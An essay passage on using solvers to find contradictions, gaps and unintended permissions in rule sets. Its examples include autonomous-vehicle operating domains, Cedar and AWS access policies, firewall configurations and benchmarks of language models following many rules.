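A solver can check conditional rules against every possible situation at once. In published tests, it usually takes less than a second to find a contradiction or a revision that permits something new. It can check whether the rules match what their author wanted only if the author states that separately. Long rule sets tend to contain more errors, so shortening them helps, though most ways of doing so exclude some situations the system could have handled.

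### A fog rule, line by line

In the fog example from ASAM's concept paper, a vehicle may drive at up to 80 km/h, but at no more than 40 km/h in heavy fog. As mentioned earlier, the second of the paper's two draft notations, Syntax 2, gets this wrong. Apart from a line that sets the unit of speed, the definition has four lines:

1. `DETERMINE speed_high WHEN speed (> 40 AND =< 80)` gives a name to the high speeds.
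2. `DETERMINE speed_low WHEN speed (=< 40)` gives a name to the low speeds.
3. `UNSUITABLE speed_high WHEN heavy_fog` excludes the high speeds in heavy fog, as intended.
4. `SUITABLE speed_safe AND speed_low EXCEPT WHEN heavy_fog` permits the low speeds, but not in heavy fog, where they are the only ones the vehicle should use.

The fourth line also uses the name `speed_safe`, which no line defines. It may be a mistake for `speed_high`. If so, "AND" has to join two items in a list, because no speed is both high and low.

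Even on that generous reading, the result depends on whether the definition is restrictive or permissive. The first two lines just define names, so the definition excludes speeds above 80 km/h only if it is restrictive. The table applies when the rest of the ODD allows both kinds of weather.

| | Intended | Syntax 1 | Syntax 2, restrictive | Syntax 2, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30 km/h, clear** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
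| **80 km/h, clear** | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **100 km/h, clear** | no | no | no | yes |
| **30 km/h, heavy fog** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **60 km/h, heavy fog** | no | no | no | no |
| **100 km/h, heavy fog** | no | no | no | yes |

In permissive mode, the vehicle may drive through heavy fog at 100 km/h but not at 30 km/h. Syntax 1 has only a small error, since it requires a speed below 80 km/h instead of at most 80 km/h.

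A reviewer could easily miss the larger error because the definition passes the obvious tests. It correctly excludes a high speed in fog and allows an ordinary speed in clear air. Only a test with a slow car in fog reveals the error. In restrictive mode, replacing the last two lines with `SUITABLE speed_low` and `SUITABLE speed_high EXCEPT WHEN heavy_fog` would fix it.

### Common faults

Two sensible rules can contradict each other in some situations. Suppose a motorway has a minimum speed of 60 km/h, and the vehicle may not exceed 40 km/h in heavy fog. Neither rule bans driving on the motorway in heavy fog, but together they leave the vehicle with no permitted speed there.

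One rule can also make another redundant. A new limit of 60 km/h in heavy fog has no effect while the limit of 40 is in force. A solver can find such rules by removing each one in turn and checking whether what is permitted changes in any situation. Deleting a redundant rule doesn't change what the definition permits, but it may remove a useful backstop. If a later update drops the limit of 40, the limit of 60 would take effect.

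A gap is a situation that no rule covers, such as 100 km/h in the second notation. The default then applies, and the author may not have considered it.

Exceptions can widen a domain even though they seem to make it more precise. Suppose an engineer changes "in heavy fog, at most 40 km/h" to "in heavy fog on ordinary roads, at most 40 km/h". The extra condition makes the rule apply less often, so the car may now drive at 80 km/h on a foggy motorway. AWS's discount rule for limited editions went wrong in the same way.

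A prohibition can also fail when the software can't evaluate it. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar, the permissions language behind AWS's agent gateway, ignores any rule that produces an error. A failed prohibition may therefore allow more actions, whereas a failed permission allows fewer. For example, a rule against emailing confidential data could produce an error if a call has no field for the data class, and another rule might then let the email through. Cedar's validator warns rule writers when a rule reads an optional field without first checking that it exists.

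ASAM's concept paper calls for software that checks combined ODDs for inconsistencies. The user needs it lists include letting a test engineer know whether an ODD contradicts itself.

### A snowy shoulder

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates an ODD into logic and passes it to the Z3 solver. The method comes from Aniculaesei and colleagues (2023), whose version required engineers to translate each ODD by hand. VeriODD reads the ODD from YAML, one of the formats that OpenODD supports.

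The example is a parking assistant. It works in a parking lot that is longer than 12 metres and on a curve. It doesn't work if the surface has a puddle or snow and the lot is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. Either condition alone is acceptable, so a puddle is fine away from those two locations. In logic, the ODD is

(length > 12 m ∧ curve) ∧ ¬((puddle ∨ snow) ∧ (shoulder ∨ partly in lane))

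where ∨ means "or". This one exclusion covers four forbidden pairs. Now suppose the car finds a lot that is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder:

1. The length is over 12 metres and the lot is on a curve, so the first bracket is true.
2. The surface has snow, so "puddle or snow" is true.
3. The location is the shoulder, so "shoulder or partly in lane" is true.
4. The forbidden combination is therefore present, and the "not" in front of it makes the second half of the formula false.

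The solver finds that the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of values fits both the ODD and this situation, so the assistant must not operate. If the user checks only the first bracket, the solver accepts the same lot, which confirms that the exclusion caused the rejection.

Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 unit tests, which compare the tool's translations with the expected text. The tests are good evidence that the translator does what its developers intended, but they can't show that an ODD describes the vehicle correctly. The printed translation of the parking example stores the length as a whole number, so it can't represent a 12.5-metre lot. It also stores the surface as free text, and its exclusion names only puddles and snow, so a lot on the shoulder with the surface "ice" would pass.

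The team also checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against an ODD with six variables and another with 1,000. The total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. This is encouraging for checking recorded drives, but it is little evidence of how long the solver would take on searches that leave values open. Those searches are harder than checking a situation that fixes every value, where the solver only has to work out whether one formula is true.

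A missing value makes the answer less reliable. Suppose the car has data showing that the lot is on the shoulder but can't detect the surface. The solver may then assign any surface, including a dry one, and report that the formula is satisfiable, which shows only that the lot could be acceptable. A cautious system would check whether any possible surface would put the lot outside the ODD, and operate only if none would.

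### What a "consistent" verdict means

VeriODD can also check an ODD without a particular situation. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, the tool classifies the ODD as consistent. This shows only that at least one situation satisfies the ODD.

Suppose the parking example has three surfaces (dry, puddle, snow), three locations (marked bay, shoulder, partly in lane), two lengths (long enough or not) and two shapes (curved or straight). That makes 36 situations, of which the ODD accepts five. If the author forgot the exclusion, the ODD would accept nine and still be consistent, as it would if it accepted all 36. On the same generous reading, the faulty fog definition is also consistent, because it accepts 30 km/h in clear air.

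More specific questions would catch the fog error. An author can ask whether the ODD accepts any situation with heavy fog, then ask the same about every other value the vehicle should be able to handle. For the earlier domain with ten attributes, this takes 40 questions. Asking about all 720 pairs of values would also reveal forbidden pairs that no single rule mentions. Someone still has to decide which exclusions were intentional.

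### Comparing two versions of a policy

Many rule changes are meant to leave permissions unchanged or only tighten them. A solver can check this without knowing the purpose of the rules. As in Progent, it searches for a request that only the new version permits. A second search, for a request that only the old version permits, shows whether the change has removed any permissions. If both searches find nothing, the two versions are equivalent.

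Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, give an example from an application for to-do lists. One rule lets every user create a list and see the lists they own. Another forbids interns to create lists. A developer combines them into a single rule that lets every user except interns do both things:

old: (create ∨ view) ∧ ¬(create ∧ intern)

new: (create ∨ view) ∧ ¬intern

The solver finds a request that the old rules allow and the new, shorter version denies, although the two look equivalent. In this request, an intern called Aaron asks to see his own lists. To fix the new version, the developer has to limit the exception to creating lists, which brings back the original combination of conditions.

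A later change to the taxonomy can also make a correct revision wrong. Another of the paper's examples merges two rules, each permitting exactly one action on a code repository, into one rule that lists both actions. At first, the merged rule permits the same actions as the original two. But in Cedar, if somebody later adds a more specific action beneath either of those actions, the merged rule permits it too, while the original rules would not.

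These checks were fast on three example applications. The median time to translate and compare two versions ranged across the applications from about 45 to 120 milliseconds when the versions were equivalent, and from 55 to 134 milliseconds when they weren't. All three applications are small, so the times don't show how well the method would handle thousands of rules.

Cedar's designers left out general loops and allowed only simple text matching, so the solver can always reach an answer in principle. Rego, a popular alternative, can express more, but Cutler and colleagues point out that it belongs to a family of languages for which no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. The same trade-off applies to checking an operating domain. A rule that calls an arbitrary program may describe the vehicle better, but a solver can't analyse it in the same way.

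Comparing versions doesn't help if the first version was wrong. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system in which a language model writes Cedar policies, points out that many requirements can also be written as policies. Its developers set these requirements before the model starts writing. For the confidential email, a company could write one policy as a ceiling, which permits everything except emailing confidential data to outsiders, and another as a floor, which permits only sending outsiders the public price list. The solver can then check that the agent's actual policy permits everything the floor permits and nothing the ceiling forbids. The company needs the floor as well as the ceiling because a policy that refuses everything would satisfy the ceiling.

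### Summarising a policy

Some users don't know what to ask a solver, so AWS also produces summaries of who has access to a resource. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, describe the method behind its Access Analyzer, which the company launched in December 2019. One example is a policy with three statements:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
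- Allow requests from organisation 2.
- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

The policy's statements must be checked together, because a denial can cancel part of any permission. There are too many possible requests to list, with 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses. But the policy names only two networks and two organisations. All other networks have the same effect, as do all other organisations, so three kinds of network and three kinds of organisation give nine cases that cover every request.

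| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Network B** | allowed | denied | denied |
| **Any other** | denied | allowed | denied |

The tool starts with the broadest description, "any network and any organisation", and uses a solver to check whether it covers any permitted request that no narrower description covers. If not, the tool splits the description into narrower ones and checks those. In this example, six checks produce three findings: access is open to requests from network A, requests from organisation 2, and requests from network B that also come from organisation 1.

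Each finding is an independent list, and together the findings cover all five permitted cases plus a sixth, organisation 2 on network B, which the policy denies. This error is safe for a reviewer, because if every finding is acceptable, so is the whole policy. Replacing the policy with its summary would be unsafe, because the summary would permit the sixth case. An exact summary would need an exception, "organisation 2, except on network B", and the tool avoids exceptions because they made the original policy hard to read.

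To test the method, Backes and colleagues took a random sample of 1,387 policies in use and discarded those with fewer than ten possible findings, which left 165. Each finding took less than 430 milliseconds, except in one policy, where it took 2,267. For 64% of the 165 policies, the summary contained at most a fifth of the possible findings. The discarded policies made up 88% of the sample, which suggests that most access policies are fairly simple and that the difficult combinations are concentrated in a minority.

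### Errors in large rule sets

Some of the best evidence on how people manage long lists of rules comes from firewalls, which decide which network traffic may pass based on its source, its destination and the service it uses. Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, checked 84 sets of firewall rules that companies had used between 2003 and 2005 for 36 types of error. In 42% of the sets, outsiders could reach Microsoft file-sharing services that internet worms had often attacked. More than 60% of the sets had a rule that allowed any service to reach any destination.

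Wool measured the complexity of most of the firewalls by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections, then adding the number of computers and groups that the rules refer to. The number of errors rose with complexity C, roughly as

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀ C − 10.

This predicts 6 types of error at a complexity of 100, 14 at 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. Newer versions of the firewall software made no clear difference in this study. An earlier study by Wool, of 37 rule sets and 12 types of error, also found more errors in more complex rule sets.

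Wool concludes that companies should use several small firewalls instead of one large one, but the formula doesn't quite support this. Ten firewalls with a complexity of 100 each would have about 60 errors in total, compared with 14 in one firewall with a complexity of 1,000. The comparison is rough because Wool counted each type of error only once per firewall. Splitting the rules may still reduce the damage, since a mistake in a small firewall exposes only the part of the network behind it.

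The sample probably overstates how bad firewalls were, because it came from companies that had bought software to audit their rules. Larger networks may also have more errors for reasons other than the length of their rule sets. But Wool counted only breaches of general good practice, so a rule that contradicted the company's own intentions, like the fog rule, would not have appeared in the results.

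### Language models with many rules

Developers often write an agent's rules into its instructions rather than into a policy engine. The model then has to apply all the rules and determine how they combine. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) had five models write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as including one word, avoiding another or ending with a particular sentence. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

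| | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Qwen 35B** | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Qwen 27B** | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Some decline is inevitable, because more rules mean more chances to break one, but the models did worse than that alone would predict. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule independently and as reliably as it did with ten rules, it would have followed all 40 in about 77% of essays. It did so in only 24%. Changing the layout of the rules or moving them to another part of the prompt did not prevent the drop.

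Stronger models can follow more rules at once. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* reported that the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 rules, each requiring a particular word in a business report. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test with newer models and found that they follow many more rules before they start to miss any. GPT-5.5 did best. However, this test measures the share of rules a model follows, while Eliav's table counts only perfect answers. A model that follows 99% of 500 rules still breaks five, and one might be the rule about confidential email.

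Following rules in essays may be harder than following permission rules, because every rule applies to every essay, whereas most permission rules don't apply to a given tool call. Many permission rules are also prohibitions, and *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a study in which models followed prohibitions almost as well when they had to do a demanding task at the same time. But with conditional rules, the model must first decide which ones apply, which the essays don't require. Kutomanov also describes tests on instructions from real agent applications, some of them conditional, in which even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

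*SafePyramid* (2026) gives models a whole written policy to apply, which is closer to what a policy engine does. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 54.2%. Checking one rule at a time raised the score of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built for such checks, from 23.6% to 52.4%. Smaller models like this one seem to have more trouble combining rules than understanding them individually. But checking rules separately requires more calls to the model, and somebody still has to decide how to combine the answers when one rule is an exception to another.

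Using a second model to check compliance can hide failures. In another study that Kutomanov cites, 65.7% of answers followed all ten of their instructions according to a model acting as judge, but 21.3% did according to a program that checked them exactly.

A policy engine such as Cedar applies every relevant rule, however many there are. Cedar typically decided a request in 4 to 11 microseconds in two of Cutler and colleagues' example applications. It therefore makes sense to put firm prohibitions in an engine wherever the necessary attributes are available, and to leave rules that need judgement to the model. People still have to understand the engine's rules, so the length of the rule set still matters.

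### Ways to shorten a rule set

Consider a car that drives at 72 km/h on ordinary roads and 108 km/h on motorways. It brakes and reacts like the car in the earlier stopping example, so on ordinary roads it needs 35 metres to stop in the dry and 50 in the wet. On motorways it needs 71 and 105. Suppose it can see this far:

| | Dry | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 200 m | 150 m | 100 m |
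| **Lit night** | 120 m | 90 m | 60 m |
| **Unlit night** | 80 m | 60 m | 40 m |

There are 18 situations, nine for each type of road. The car can stop within the distance it sees in eight of those on ordinary roads and four of those on motorways. Three conditional rules describe these 12 exactly:

- ¬(heavy rain ∧ unlit night)
- ¬(motorway ∧ heavy rain)
- ¬(motorway ∧ light rain ∧ night)

None of the three is redundant, so the author can't simply delete one. The table compares alternatives, none of which allows an unsafe situation.

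| | What the author writes | Safe situations kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional rules** | three exclusions | 12 of 12 |
| **Stopping margin** | one limit | 12 of 12 |
| **Visibility, by road type** | two limits | 11 of 12 |
| **Visibility, same for all roads** | one limit | 6 of 12 |
| **A mode for each road type** | two lists | 9 of 12 |
| **Default refusal** | two permissions | 10 of 12 |
| **Narrower plain list** | one list | 6 of 12 |

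A derived attribute combines several measurements into one. Visibility can replace rain and darkness, but a single limit for all roads has to be 105 metres, far more than the car needs on ordinary roads. With separate limits of 50 metres for ordinary roads and 105 metres for motorways, the definition needlessly excludes only dry, unlit motorways, where visibility is 80 metres and the car needs 71 to stop. Requiring a stopping margin of at least zero keeps all 12 situations, because the margin also takes account of grip.

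The stopping margin shortens the definition but adds a calculation that depends on the car estimating sight distance and grip accurately. On a motorway in heavy rain by day, the car can see 100 metres and needs 105 to stop. If it overestimates its sight distance by 10%, it will wrongly conclude that it can stop in time. The written rule only requires it to recognise heavy rain and a motorway. Subtracting 10% from every estimate would prevent this error without losing any of the 12 situations, but larger errors would need a larger allowance. Passengers would also find it harder to predict from a weather forecast whether the car will run.

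ASAM's draft notations let an author write a calculation in the ODD itself or call a function from an external program. For example, if the ODD defines heavy rain as a rainfall rate above 5 mm per hour with droplets larger than 1 mm, a solver can include that definition in its checks. With an external function, the ODD looks just as short, but a solver given only the function's name can't check what it does.

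Modes divide the domain into named parts, each with its own plain list. In the mode for ordinary roads, the best list leaves out either heavy rain or unlit nights and keeps six of the eight safe situations. In the motorway mode, the best list allows only dry weather and keeps three of the four. A person can read either list without thinking about the other, but changing modes is harder. A car on a lit ordinary road in light rain at night satisfies the first list but would leave its domain by joining a motorway, so it has to check the second list before it reaches the slip road.

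With default refusal, the author starts with no permissions and adds them one at a time. The first might allow dry weather on any road at any hour, which covers six situations. The second could allow dry weather, light rain and heavy ran on ordinary roads, by day or on lit nights, bringing the total to ten. A third, for light rain on unlit ordinary roads, and a fourth, for light rain on motorways by day, add one situation each. An author who wants a short definition can stop after two permissions. By the exchange test, at least four are needed to cover all 12 situations exactly.

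This approach also makes omissions safer. If the author forgets a permission, the car refuses to drive somewhere it could have, and users will probably complain, whereas forgetting one of the three exclusions lets the car drive where it can't stop in time. Snow is missing from both definitions, so default refusal keeps the car off snowy roads, while the exclusions alone would let it drive on all of them.

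The narrowest option is a single plain list. Three lists tie for covering the most situations, with six each: dry weather on any road, ordinary roads without heavy rain, and ordinary roads without unlit nights. Which of these loses the least use depends on how many driving hours fall in each situation. If 90% of the safe driving hours are dry, the dry-weather list loses only 10% of them, even though it excludes half of the safe situations. For a shuttle that never uses motorways in a rainy city, either of the other two lists would probably be better.
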